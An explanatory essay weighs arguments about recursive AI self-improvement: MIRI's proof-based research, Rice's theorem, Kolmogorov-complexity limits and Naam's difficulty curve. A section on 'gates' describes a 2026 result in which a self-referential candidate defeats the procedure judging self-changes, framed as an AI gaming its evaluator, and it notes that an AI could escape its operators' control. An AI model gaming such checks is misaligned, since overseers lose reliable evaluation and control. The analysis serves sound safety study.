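In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose executive director was Karnofsky, reviewed five technical results that MIRI had picked as especially noteworthy. Four concerned probabilities for mathematical statements that are too hard to prove or disprove, and one concerned systems that reason about computations like their own. Steinhardt and Amodei were among the technical advisors, and eight outside academics also wrote reviews. One staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme.

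The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but mostly unimpressive. They compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning trains large neural networks on data, and transformative AI would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have enough time to discuss the work with MIRI's researchers.

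Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it would have recommended if it had wanted MIRI to grow as much as possible. It was unsure of its judgement, since few people were qualified to assess the work, and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic. It also wanted some researchers to concentrate on how standard approaches could go wrong. The following year, it announced a further $3.75 million over three years in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), where it also recalled its earlier doubts about the research.

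The reviewers assessed whether the theorems would reduce the dangers of AI, not whether takeoff would be fast. Their warning about deep learning has become more relevant because developers now build all the leading AI systems with it. Nobody writes a neural network's goals or reasoning as axioms, so the kind of proof MIRI had in mind has no obvious starting point.

MIRI had already begun a second programme, on machine learning, in 2016. In January 2024, it announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over technical research because it thought safety research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. They still believed such an AI would be disastrous unless its designers got its goals right, but they no longer expected a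 theory to be ready before the AI was built. Some work on the original problem continued, including the 2025 research on trust by Demski and colleagues.

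## Undecidability and the judging of improvements

Steinhardt thought that a self-modifying AI could keep to changes that are easy to check. Some sceptics of a fast takeoff doubt that checking can work at all. They take a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which extends Turing's result on the halting problem, to show that no program can decide in general whether a rewrite is an improvement. An AI that couldn't tell good rewrites from bad ones would often replace itself with something worse, so runaway self-improvement would be doubtful.

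### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about properties that depend only on which output a program gives for each input, such as adding two numbers correctly. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure that always halts can give the right answer about every program. The theorem doesn't cover properties that depend on how a program arrives at its output. The Alignment Forum's page *Rice's theorem* gives the example of whether a program halts within five steps, which anyone can check by running it for five steps.

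To see why the theorem applies to improvements, suppose that an AI runs program A and that program B is better. A candidate program C first searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, then behaves exactly like B. If the search stops, C gives the same outputs as B, so it is an improvement on A. If the search never stops, C never produces any output. Correctly judging whether C is an improvement would therefore settle the conjecture. Any other program could replace the search, so a procedure that judged every candidate correctly would solve the halting problem.

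But an AI would lose nothing by rejecting C and installing B. Like the halting theorem, Rice's theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how often programs like C would turn up among the rewrites an AI might seriously consider.

### Legg's argument about proof

Shane Legg, then a doctoral student of Hutter's and later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, started from Gödel's incompleteness theorem instead. In a 2006 blog post, he sketched an argument that nobody could prove a powerful AI to be friendly, meaning safe for people. According to the blog Nintil, the sketch "wasn't solid". A commenter there summarised it roughly as saying that a proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would include a proof that it is powerful, which Gödel's theorem rules out. If this were right, a machine that accepts only proven rewrites could never approve a much more powerful successor.

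Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, also proved a theorem of this kind about programs that predict the next symbol in a sequence. He showed that incompleteness limits what mathematicians can prove about powerful predictors. The reasoning has three steps.

1. Given any predictor, someone can write a program that asks it what comes next and then outputs something else. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, and the predictor always gets its sequence wrong. So a predictor that eventually masters every computable sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n.
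2. Suppose a formal theory proves that some predictor does this for n = 1,000,000. A program of perhaps tens of thousands of bits could go through all the theory's proofs in order, stop at the first one of this kind and print the predictor.
3. The predictor would then have a complexity of only tens of thousands of bits, but by step 1 it needs about a million. So a theory that proves only true statements contains no such proof.

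Very powerful predictors exist, but beyond a certain level no proof can identify them. But the theorem sets an extreme standard, because the predictor must learn to predict every sequence up to the limit, including ones nobody will ever encounter. A developer choosing between two weather models only needs to know which one forecasts real weather better.

The commenter on Nintil suggested another way round the problem: assuming that an AI is powerful and proving that it would then be safe. Dai's proposal for approving faster provers is similar, since it requires proving only that the new prover matches the old one.

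### LaForge's argument about speed

In *Runaway AI not likely*, posted to the Extropians' mailing list, LaForge (2023) applied Rice's theorem to the question of how fast an AI could improve. He reasoned that even an expert programmer cannot predict whether new code will work on all inputs or get stuck in an endless loop, so an AI that wrote code quickly would still need time and resources to test and debug it. Because a bad rewrite might never halt, he thought the process would take at least two AIs, which would improve each other in turn and restore each other from backups. He also concluded that no single AI could become superhuman at every task, because it would get trapped at a local maximum, a design that no small change improves.

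Testing takes time, but not because of Rice's theorem. No amount of testing settles an undecidable question for every program, so an AI that insisted on certainty about all inputs might wait forever. If less than certainty is enough, designers can choose how long to test. They can use a timer to handle endless loops. For example, a small fixed program could restore the old version whenever the new one fails to respond within a minute.

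The local maximum doesn't follow from Rice's theorem either, because the theorem limits how well a program can judge other programs, not how good those programs can be. LaForge himself noted that the theorem applies to people as much as to AI, and human programmers have been improving software for decades. He considered a hard takeoff possible but unlikely, and gave two further reasons that don't depend on the theorem. An AI can't learn facts about the world without data, and it would need more hardware, which people would probably notice it acquiring.

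### The reply from finite memory

In October 2009, SL4 subscribers argued over whether the halting problem matters for real computers. One of them, John Clark, had claimed that any limit on a computer with infinite memory must also apply to a real computer, which has less. Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, replied that the halting problem is undecidable only if memory is infinite.

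Powell summarised a published method for deciding whether a program on a finite machine halts. If the processor and memory together have N possible states, the program must either halt or return to an earlier state within N + 1 steps. Each state determines the next, so a program that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same cycle for ever. For example, a device whose only memory is three bits has eight states, so nine steps are enough to determine whether a program halts.

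This is correct, and it shows what is wrong with Clark's inference. Limiting memory weakens the programs under test as well as the tester. A tester with enough extra time and memory can therefore solve the halting problem for every program that runs on a given finite machine.

But N is enormous, because a memory of n bits has 2ⁿ states. One gibibyte, less than a typical phone has, is about 8.6 billion bits, so it has 2^(8.6 billion) states, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. The researchers whose method Powell described conceded that N is usually far too large for the method to be practical.

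Powell disagreed with them. He proposed splitting a program into small functions, each using perhaps a few mebibytes of memory, and testing them separately. He thought this would leave "terabytes or less" of possible states, which would fit on the drives then on sale. However, his formula for the number of states squares the number of bits, when it should raise 2 to that power. One mebibyte is about 8.4 million bits. Squaring that gives 70 trillion, but the true number of states has about 2.5 million digits. A list with a trillion entries could cover the states of only about 40 bits.

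His method also excludes outside input, so it wouldn't apply to an AI using the internet. The advice to write code in small parts that a machine can reason about is still good, because a proof about well-organised code doesn't have to check each state separately.

### Why some verifiable changes are enough

Steinhardt's reply, that an AI only needs to find some rewrites it can verify, is stronger. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge gave the same reply to a similar argument about safety. Alfonseca and colleagues had used Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can decide in general whether a program is safe. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* answers that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while in practice people study particular ones.

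A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Design, implement and verify* observed that the argument from Rice's theorem "proves too much", since it would seem to rule out writing any useful software. Programmers get round the theorem by working out, as they write a program, why it does what they want. Someone building a calculator, for instance, needs only one program that adds, and doesn't have to sort all possible programs into those that add and those that don't.

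An AI could improve its own code in the same way. Suppose part of its code adds up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and the AI considers replacing it with the formula n(n + 1)/2. Both give 1 when n is 1. Each time n goes up by one, both totals rise by the new number, so they always agree. For n = 1,000,000, the old code performs about a million additions, while the new code performs one addition, one multiplication and one division. The AI can verify this improvement completely, although no procedure could decide for every program whether it computes the same sum.

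This answers the claim that an AI can never know a rewrite is good, but it doesn't show that verifiable rewrites would lead to an intelligence explosion. It is often possible to prove that a faster calculation gives the same results, but much harder to prove that a change will help a system learn from new data. If an AI could make only such speed-ups, its progress might stop, like that of Yampolskiy's self-optimising compiler.

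### A rewrite that defeats its gate

The reply also assumes that the rewrites are meant to be easy to understand. This may not hold if an AI has learned which changes its developers' tests will accept. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They use "gate" to mean the automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed self-change, such as a test suite or a reward model (a trained model that scores other systems' outputs).

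An ideal gate would be sound (it never accepts a change that isn't an improvement) and complete (it never rejects one that is). Moser and colleagues prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can be both. Their proof uses a very simple score, which is 1 if a program halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program outputs 0, so its score is 0.

A candidate q could run the gate on itself and then do the opposite of what the verdict calls for. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can use its own text in this way.

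- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no better than the current program, so the gate has accepted a change that isn't an improvement.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is better than the current program, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit recipe for building, for any given gate, a candidate that defeats it, which they see as a formal version of an AI gaming its evaluator. The same construction works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, such as an AI's average reward in a simulated world, as long as some programs score higher than others.

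Rejecting q does little harm in this example, because when the gate rejects q, q does exactly what the one-line program "print 1" does, and the gate could accept that program instead. One might therefore ask only for a search procedure that returns some improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one, even if it misjudges some candidates.

Moser and colleagues prove that this is impossible too, even if the search procedure can read the code that generates the proposals. They construct a generator that proposes one candidate and then the current program over and over. The candidate outputs 0 if the search selects it and 1 otherwise. If the search selects the candidate, the choice isn't an improvement. If the search returns nothing or selects the current program, it misses the only improvement proposed.

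This works only because the generator is built to defeat one search procedure. If the list also included "print 1", the search could return that. An AI company can't assume that its own generator is harmless, since a system that developers reward for getting changes accepted may learn to exploit the gate. But the theorem doesn't show that every generator will exploit the gate, or that a gate will fail often.

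Moser and colleagues also consider three ways one might try to repair the gate:

- **Randomness.** Suppose the gate may toss coins, as long as it is wrong at most a third of the time on any candidate. If it tosses three coins, a program can run it with all eight possible outcomes and go with the majority. This gives a gate without coins that is always right, which the first theorem rules out.
- **Secrecy.** If the AI can't see the gate's code, it can't use the recipe to write q. A candidate that defeats the gate still exists, so the guarantee fails, but in practice the gate is safer if nobody can find that candidate. The AI may still learn to predict the gate from its past decisions.
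- **Human judgement.** The theorems cover only fully automatic gates, so they don't limit a gate that consults people. They also don't show that people would judge the changes correctly.

### How time limits restore the guarantees

Real developers limit how long they test a program and how many candidates they consider. Moser and colleagues show that the guarantees hold again under these limits. Suppose each program has a million steps to output 1, and the gate considers 100 candidates. The gate runs the current program and then each candidate for up to a million steps, and accepts the first candidate that scores higher than the current program. The tests take at most about 101 million steps. The time to generate each candidate is also limited, so the whole procedure always finishes.

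The self-referential candidate no longer works because it would have to run the gate before giving its output. The gate tests each program for up to a million steps, so running it takes more than a million steps, and the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

The gate can calculate new limits each round, as long as it fixes them before testing begins. But its guarantee covers only the time-limited score. A program that would output the right answer one step after the deadline counts as a failure.

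### Improvements that proof-based gates miss

Another option is to accept a change only if it comes with a proof that it is an improvement, as the Gödel machine does. If the proof system proves only true statements, every change accepted under this rule is an improvement. But Moser and colleagues show that the rule must also miss infinitely many improvements when there is no time limit.

To see why, think of an improvement as a pair consisting of a current program and a better one. By going through all possible proofs in order, a computer could list every pair the gate can accept. But no computer can list every true improvement, because one that could would solve the halting problem. Take any program X, and let X′ be the program that runs X and then outputs 1. The program "print 1" is better than X′ exactly when X never halts. We could therefore find out whether X halts by running it while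 checking the list. Eventually either X would halt or the pair (X′, "print 1") would appear.

The gate's list must therefore lack infinitely many pairs. If it lacked only finitely many, a programmer could complete it by hand.

A proof-based gate that misses infinitely many improvements can still accept infinitely many others, since there are endless ways to write the same program. In the argument above, the difficulty is proving that the current program fails. Once that is proven, every improvement under this simple score has a proof, which is a record of the new program running until it outputs 1. With more demanding goals, such as answering every input correctly, the gate can miss improvements even when the current program is known to fail. The theorem doesn't show whether the missed improvements would have mattered.

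### A rising score and a falling one

A gate that judges every change correctly by its own time-limited score can still let a system get worse. Moser and colleagues show this with a series of programs tested on several tasks. With ten tasks, the first program solves all of them but takes slightly longer than the time limit on each, so its measured score is 0. Each update lets the program finish one more task within the limit but leaves it unable to solve another.

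| Updates so far | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates because the measured score rises each time, from 0 to 5, while the true score falls from 10 to 5. None of these programs refers to itself or is designed to fool the gate. A rule that no single task may get worse wouldn't help, because the gate had already counted each broken task as a failure when its answer came too late.

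Moser and colleagues suggest retesting occasionally with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. They do not establish how fast such losses could grow if the AI adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

The true score in this example can't keep falling. Any task that a program solves in time also counts towards its true score, so the true score can't be lower than the measured one. If the updates continued until the measured score reached 10, the true score would be 10 as well. Real tests often lack this guarantee, since an AI can pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it and still fail at the work the test is supposed to represent. And if users need their answers within the time limit, the measured score is what matters to them, and all five updates are real improvements.

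### Whether self-improvement is "ill-posed"

Moser and colleagues write that their impossibility theorems describe the worst case and "do not imply that self-improvement cannot occur". Majumdar had drawn a stronger conclusion in *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026), that self-improvement schemes are "ill-posed" if they rely on an AI certifying its own general intelligence.

Majumdar defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance, and a budget of computing time and other resources. An agent counts as an AGI if it meets nine conditions, such as succeeding on most of the tasks and using experience with earlier tasks to do better on new ones. Because these conditions depend only on the agent's behaviour, Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to conclude that no program can decide correctly for every agent whether it is an AGI. He infers from this that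 an agent cannot certify that its successor is one.

The budget in the definition undermines this argument. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely tasks and an agent has a million steps for each. A program could run any agent on all of them in about a billion steps, plus the time to simulate the tasks, and calculate its success rate exactly. It could check the other conditions in the same way if they also involved a finite number of cases. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it concerns programs that may run without limit. Moser and colleagues have a result on time limits that is more relevant to such cases, and they extend it to agents that interact with a simulated environment.

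An exact success rate may be impossible to calculate when there are infinitely many possible tasks. But a random sample of 10,000 tasks would give an estimate within about one percentage point of the true rate, with 95% confidence.

Majumdar also proves that an agent can lose its AGI status when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose the definition allows a 5% failure rate, and an agent fails at only one task, which has never come up. If that task grows to 6% of the mix, the agent no longer qualifies. This is a reasonable warning to anyone who tests a successor on past tasks. Majumdar describes the necessary change as arbitrarily small, but in this example it has to be more than 5%.

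More generally, a self-improving AI needs good evidence that one particular successor is better than the current version, not a procedure that is right about every possible agent. Even a Gödel machine doesn't need a verdict on every rewrite, because it ignores the ones it can't prove useful. Majumdar accepts that an agent may improve on the tasks it observes. His argument therefore works only against a scheme that requires an exact verdict on every agent and sets no limits that would make one possible. Moser and colleagues' conclusion follows from their theorems, but neither paper establishes a general case against recursive self-improvement.

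Neither paper contains a rate of improvement. Majumdar says his results don't rely on "rates of adaptation", and Moser and colleagues count rounds without saying how long each one lasts, so the five updates in their example could take minutes or years.

As with Fidika's argument, the speed depends on how long each test takes, but also on how many tests can run at once. Suppose each round tests 100 candidates for an hour each. One machine needs 100 hours per round and completes 21 rounds in 90 days. With 100 machines, each round takes an hour, so 2,160 rounds fit into the same period, ignoring the time needed to generate candidates. Estimating the speed also requires knowing how much each round adds to the AI's ability, which none of these theorems specifies.

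## Limits from information and from computational difficulty

Some sceptics think that each round of self-improvement could add only a little to an AI's ability. Their first main argument, from information theory, is that a program cut off from the outside world cannot write a program much more complex than itself. Their second is that designing a better AI gets harder faster than the designers get better, so the gains shrink.

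### A machine with a model number

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million 1s in a row have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The first million digits of π look random, but their complexity is also low because a short program can calculate them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, since no program much shorter than the full list of results is likely to output them. A machine's complexity is the complexity of its complete description, which for a program is its code.

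Mahoney claimed on SL4 in June 2008 that no Turing machine can output a machine of greater complexity than its own. This is nearly right. If machine A outputs machine B, then "run A and take its output" describes B, so B's shortest description can be slightly longer than A's, but not much longer.

Peter de Blanc, another subscriber, used this gap to construct a counterexample. He imagined a machine that builds a copy of itself but raises the model number in the copy's memory by one. Each copy does the same, so the machine has infinitely many different descendants. Only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, because there are only finitely many short programs, so some descendant must be more complex than the first machine. The parent of the earliest such descendant is no more complex than the first machine, so it has built something more complex than itself.

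In reply, Thomas McCabe accepted the counterexample and gave the correct theorem, which states that the complexity of a program's output is at most the sum of the complexities of the program and its input, plus a small constant.

### Forty bits in a trillion generations

The small constant might seem to let complexity build up, a few bits at a time, over many generations. For a machine with no input and no source of randomness, it hardly does. Call the original machine M₀ and the result of n rewrites Mₙ. Anyone can describe Mₙ completely by giving M₀, an instruction to run each machine and then run whatever it outputs, and the number n at which to stop. So

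K(Mₙ) ≤ K(M₀) + log₂ n + c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity, log₂ n is roughly the number of binary digits in n, and c is a constant that covers the instruction.

After a trillion rewrites, log₂ n is about 40, so the machine has gained at most about 40 bits plus the constant. Doubling the number of rewrites allows only one more bit. De Blanc's machine adds only the number n, so it gains about as much as the formula permits.

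Mahoney's claim therefore needs only a small correction. The corrected version would still limit self-improvement if a more capable program had to be more complex.

### Complexity and ability

Chess shows that a program could become far more capable while gaining hardly any complexity. The rules fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position. A program of a few thousand bits could find that move by working through every possible continuation, so a table of perfect moves for all of the roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions has a complexity of only a few thousand bits. But at 10¹⁸ positions a second, going through the positions once would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ years, more than 200 million times the age of the universe. If a slow program could rewrite itself into one that played perfectly in a second, its complexity would hardly increase.

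McCabe made a similar point about hardware. A billion personal computers are not much more complex than one, since a short description covers all the copies, but they can do far more work.

A Twitter user named Anton later revived the argument from Kolmogorov complexity. The LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* argued in response that a better predictor need not be more complex. A commenter there compared two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. The second program predicts better and can be much shorter.

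Another commenter gave the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero after one game and AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, because the code that produces them differs only in the number of games to play. But someone who wants a strong opponent now would prefer the second. Kolmogorov complexity leaves out running time, which much self-improvement would save.

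Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complexity and Intelligence*, had traced the mistake to the inference that a program can solve more problems by becoming more complex. A program that solves the halting problem for every program of up to N bits must, provably, have a complexity of at least about N bits. But a program can also raise its complexity without limit by storing random digits, which makes it no better at mathematics. Legg's theorem about predictors doesn't support the inference either, because it shows only that very powerful predictors must be complex.

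Yudkowsky also imagined a short program that simulates a whole universe, in which intelligent beings evolve and build a civilisation across many galaxies. If the program is 400 bits long, that universe as a whole has a complexity of about 400 bits. The civilisation would still be vastly better at mathematics than the person who wrote the program, whose brain takes far more than 400 bits to describe.

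The theorem does set a limit, but one far beyond what any takeoff would require. Yudkowsky's example is the busy beaver number for 100 states, the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with 100 states can take before it halts. He agreed that a self-improving mind without senses shouldn't be able to work this number out.

### Facts that a program has to observe

The argument from complexity is right on one point, that an AI can't gain new information about the outside world just by rewriting itself. If someone tosses a coin and hides it, neither the AI nor any successor it designs can find out how it landed without looking. A sealed-off AI could become very good at mathematics, but it could not discover which proteins a new virus carries.

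Real AI systems receive data from outside. McCabe thought this made the issue moot, because the input to any real device is hugely complex. A one-gigabit-per-second internet connection delivers 40 bits in 40 nanoseconds, as many as a sealed-off machine could gain from a trillion rewrites. Most incoming data is useless or repetitive, but the logarithmic limit no longer applies.

The commenter who used the AlphaZero example listed several ways an AI could make fuller use of its existing abilities, none of which requires it to create facts from nothing. It could prove more consequences of the axioms it knows, study more of the available data, including the roughly 100,000 years of video on YouTube, or run a million copies of itself in parallel.

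A lack of outside data could still slow a takeoff if the AI needs measurements that nobody has made yet. The delay would then depend on how long the experiments take, which information theory doesn't determine.

### Testing for higher intelligence

Mahoney also claimed in June 2008 that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart". Yudkowsky later dismissed the claim about producing one as sophistry, joking that by this logic Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist. The claim about testing is harder to answer, because an AI that improves itself on purpose needs a way to recognise an improvement.

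Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who later worked on AI safety, sent the list some toy models of self-improvement that used agents artificially crippled by their designer. Mahoney objected that such an agent would need to be able to tell whether its offspring was free of the handicap, and that the offspring could never become more intelligent than the original, uncrippled agent. Armstrong had already called his model crude. He thought he had shown that very simple agents could improve themselves, and that people had rough ways of measuring intelligence above the human level. He admitted that this left a big gap, since neither result showed that agents at human level or above could improve themselves.

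Mahoney partly answered his own claim by noting that an agent can recognise an ability it lacks by setting problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, it can multiply two 1,000-digit prime numbers and ask its offspring to find the factors. The agent can easily check the answer, but nobody knows how to find it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

He also considered letting a parent play chess against a randomly modified copy of itself, with the loser dying. The copy might cheat, for instance by killing its opponent after losing its queen. And if the agents ever played perfectly, their games could no longer show which was more capable. Factoring avoids this limit because the numbers can always be made longer.

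Mahoney still objected that nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People think it is hard because many have tried and failed to find a fast method. He concluded that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them. But a parent can compare its offspring with itself without proof that a problem is hard. If the offspring factors longer numbers than the parent can in the same time, it is better at factoring.

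This refutes the general claim that no agent can test for an ability beyond its own, but it doesn't show that an AI could test for everything that makes a good AI designer. It is easy to check whether new code runs faster, but much harder to judge a research plan that would take two years to produce results.

### Mahoney's formal model

In September 2008, Mahoney told the SL4 mailing list that he had written a "rather trivial" self-improving program and drafted a paper that formally defined recursive self-improvement. *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes the 2010 version. In this model, a goal is a function that gives each output a score. A program has the goal if its score never falls as it gets more running time, and always eventually rises again. One program improves on another if, roughly, it scores higher in the same time. A program is recursively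 self-improving if it can output an improved version of itself, that version can output a further improvement, and so on for ever.

Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth version grows at most in proportion to log n. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice. That is correct if knowledge means facts about the world that the program didn't start with, but the bound doesn't limit the program's score. Suppose the score is the number the program prints, and the nth version prints n × t when it has t steps to run. Each version writes the next by raising n by one. After a trillion rewrites, the program scores a trillion times as high as at the start, and its complexity has grown by about 40 bits.

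The example also shows a flaw in the definition, because the program could store n as data and increase it instead of rewriting itself. Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, made this objection on the list, arguing that a program's code and data do not really differ, so self-rewriting is an illusion. Mahoney agreed that his definitions did not distinguish recursive self-improvement from any simple program that would do better with more time.

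He then returned to his June challenge's condition that recursive self-improvement must use no outside information, and used it to exclude machine learning, human education and evolution. Developers build today's leading AI systems with machine learning, so a limit on self-improvement without outside information has little bearing on how those systems will improve.

### Yampolskiy's list of limits

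Yampolskiy collected many other arguments against recursive self-improvement, including some based on Löb's theorem and Rice's theorem. He begins with physics, since any program needs hardware and the laws of nature limit how fast matter can compute. These limits are real, but they are far above what today's computers can reach. The physicist Seth Lloyd, whose work Yampolskiy cites, calculated that one kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The fastest supercomputers weigh many tonnes and perform about 10¹⁸.

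Some tasks also have a ceiling on performance. Researchers have solved checkers, for example, and a program that plays it perfectly can't get better. AI design might have a ceiling too, but nobody knows where it would be.

Limited self-knowledge could also constrain self-improvement. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI might be too simple to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. As the AI became more complex, understanding itself might take exponentially more intelligence, so even an AI that began with a full understanding could lose it. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. This is a real possibility, but an AI can make a component faster without understanding the whole system, as human engineers do.

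Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program R cannot solve a certain problem. If R could rewrite itself into a program that solves it, the rewriting would count as part of R's solution, so R could already solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption.

The contradiction disappears once we count time. Suppose R needs 1,000 hours to solve a problem of some kind, but can spend ten hours writing a successor that needs only one. In a sense, R could already solve such a problem in 11 hours, by writing the successor and running it. But if R has a thousand of these problems to solve, writing the successor cuts the total from a million hours to 1,010, which most people would call an improvement.

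After listing these limits, Yampolskiy concludes that people are probably very far from the upper bounds. An AI that approached those bounds would look superintelligent to us even if its improvement eventually stopped. His survey leaves open whether takeoff would last seconds or years.

### Von Neumann's threshold and its 2026 revival

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann considered why machines seemed to make only things simpler than themselves, while living things had evolved into more complex forms. He suggested that machines below a critical size could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves.

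This does not conflict with the logarithmic limit, because von Neumann used "complexity" to mean "the potentiality to do things", not the length of a description. His self-reproducing machine can also pick up information from outside. It passes a copy of its own blueprint to its offspring, so random damage to the blueprint can give them new abilities.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a similar threshold for AI. They define it by introspection, meaning a system's ability to simulate its own operation and use the result to change itself, and conjecture that no system can keep improving itself recursively without this ability. They also mention Kolmogorov complexity as a possible substitute for von Neumann's informal idea, but don't assume that it yields a threshold for language models.

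They use Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own text, to show that a program can simulate its own code for a set number of steps. Another of Yampolskiy's limits is that a system needs all its memory to model itself and has none left for the result. This limit doesn't apply to a Turing machine, which never runs out of tape. A real computer would need spare memory and extra time, but it could simulate only the part it would change.

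Zhang and colleagues also adopt a classification from Yampolskiy's survey with three levels of self-change:

- rewriting code without improving it, as some computer viruses do to disguise themselves
- improving performance while the underlying method stays the same
- improving the ability to improve

They place nearly all current language-model systems on the middle level. They point out that when a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers, the gains tend to stop after a few rounds. In their view, current systems are still below the introspection threshold.

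The evidence fits this view, but it also fits a simpler explanation, which Zhang and colleagues discuss. A model that revises its answers without outside feedback often can't tell which ones are wrong, so better feedback might help even if the model's introspection doesn't improve. Also, the conjecture is about systems that improve without human help, whereas an AI company can supply the missing description of a model, along with the tests and the computers. Zhang and colleagues give no figure for the threshold, and they accept that crossing it wouldn't guarantee steady gains in performance.

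### Naam's argument from difficulty

The argument from difficulty would apply even to an AI with unlimited data. Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer who has taught at Singularity University, made this argument in an early 2014 guest post on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. An updated version, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, begins with computational chemistry. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than when the field began in the 1950s, yet chemists still can't solve the exact equations for systems with more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods take time proportional to the square of the system's size, so a system ten times as large takes a hundred times as long.

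Naam supposed that designing intelligence is a problem of this kind. An AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could then design one 40% more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be only 19%, and all the gains together would at most double the first AI's intelligence.

A simple rule reproduces his figures. Suppose the human team has ability 1, and designing an AI of ability x takes x² units of work. A designer does 4 units of work for each unit of its ability. The team does 4 units and builds an AI of ability 2. That AI does 8 units, so it can build one of ability √8, or about 2.83, which is 41% better. The next reaches 3.36, a gain of 19%. The series approaches 4, because an AI of ability 4 does 16 units of work, which is just enough to design another AI of ability 4.

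In the original post, Naam wrote that the second AI would be only 70% as intelligent as the first. The writer Gwern objected in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this makes no sense, because the first AI could produce an equally intelligent AI by copying itself. Naam seems to have reached the figure by taking the square root of 2, about 1.41, which is roughly 70% of 2. By the same calculation, the human team could have built an AI only as intelligent as itself. The updated figures avoid this problem.

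In a follow-up post, Naam presented a chart by a reader, Paul Baumbart, comparing levels of difficulty, and concluded that almost any difficulty worse than linear rules out a runaway. Under the same rule, the outcome depends heavily on the exact level of difficulty. In the table, designing an AI of ability x takes work proportional to x to the power p, and abilities are given as multiples of the original team's.

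| p | 1st AI | 2nd AI | 3rd AI | 10th AI | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,024 | none |
| 1.1 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 108 | 2,048 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Growth levels off whenever p is above 1, as Naam says, but with p at 1.1 it levels off at about 2,000 times the ability of the team that built the first AI. Few people would call that a failed takeoff. Gwern argued more generally that neither Good nor the writer Vernor Vinge, whom Naam was criticising, required intelligence to grow without limit. An AI could escape its operators' control even if its intelligence eventually stopped growing.

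The ceilings also depend on each AI starting its design from scratch. Suppose p is 2 but each AI can add its work to everything its predecessors did. The second AI then reaches an ability of 3.5 and the third 5.1, and later ones gain nearly 2 each. Ability grows without a ceiling, but steadily rather than explosively. Human researchers build on earlier work, and an AI presumably would too.

### Gwern's replies

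Gwern's most damaging objection is that Naam assumed fixed resources. Naam's follow-up let an AI design better hardware for itself, but not get hardware in other ways. If ten times as many computers let each AI do ten times as much work, the ceiling for p = 2 rises from 4 to 40. For p = 3, it rises from 2.8 to about 9. In practice, the gain might be smaller, because some research steps have to wait for others. But an AI that earned money, or a company that owned the AI, could buy a great deal of hardware.

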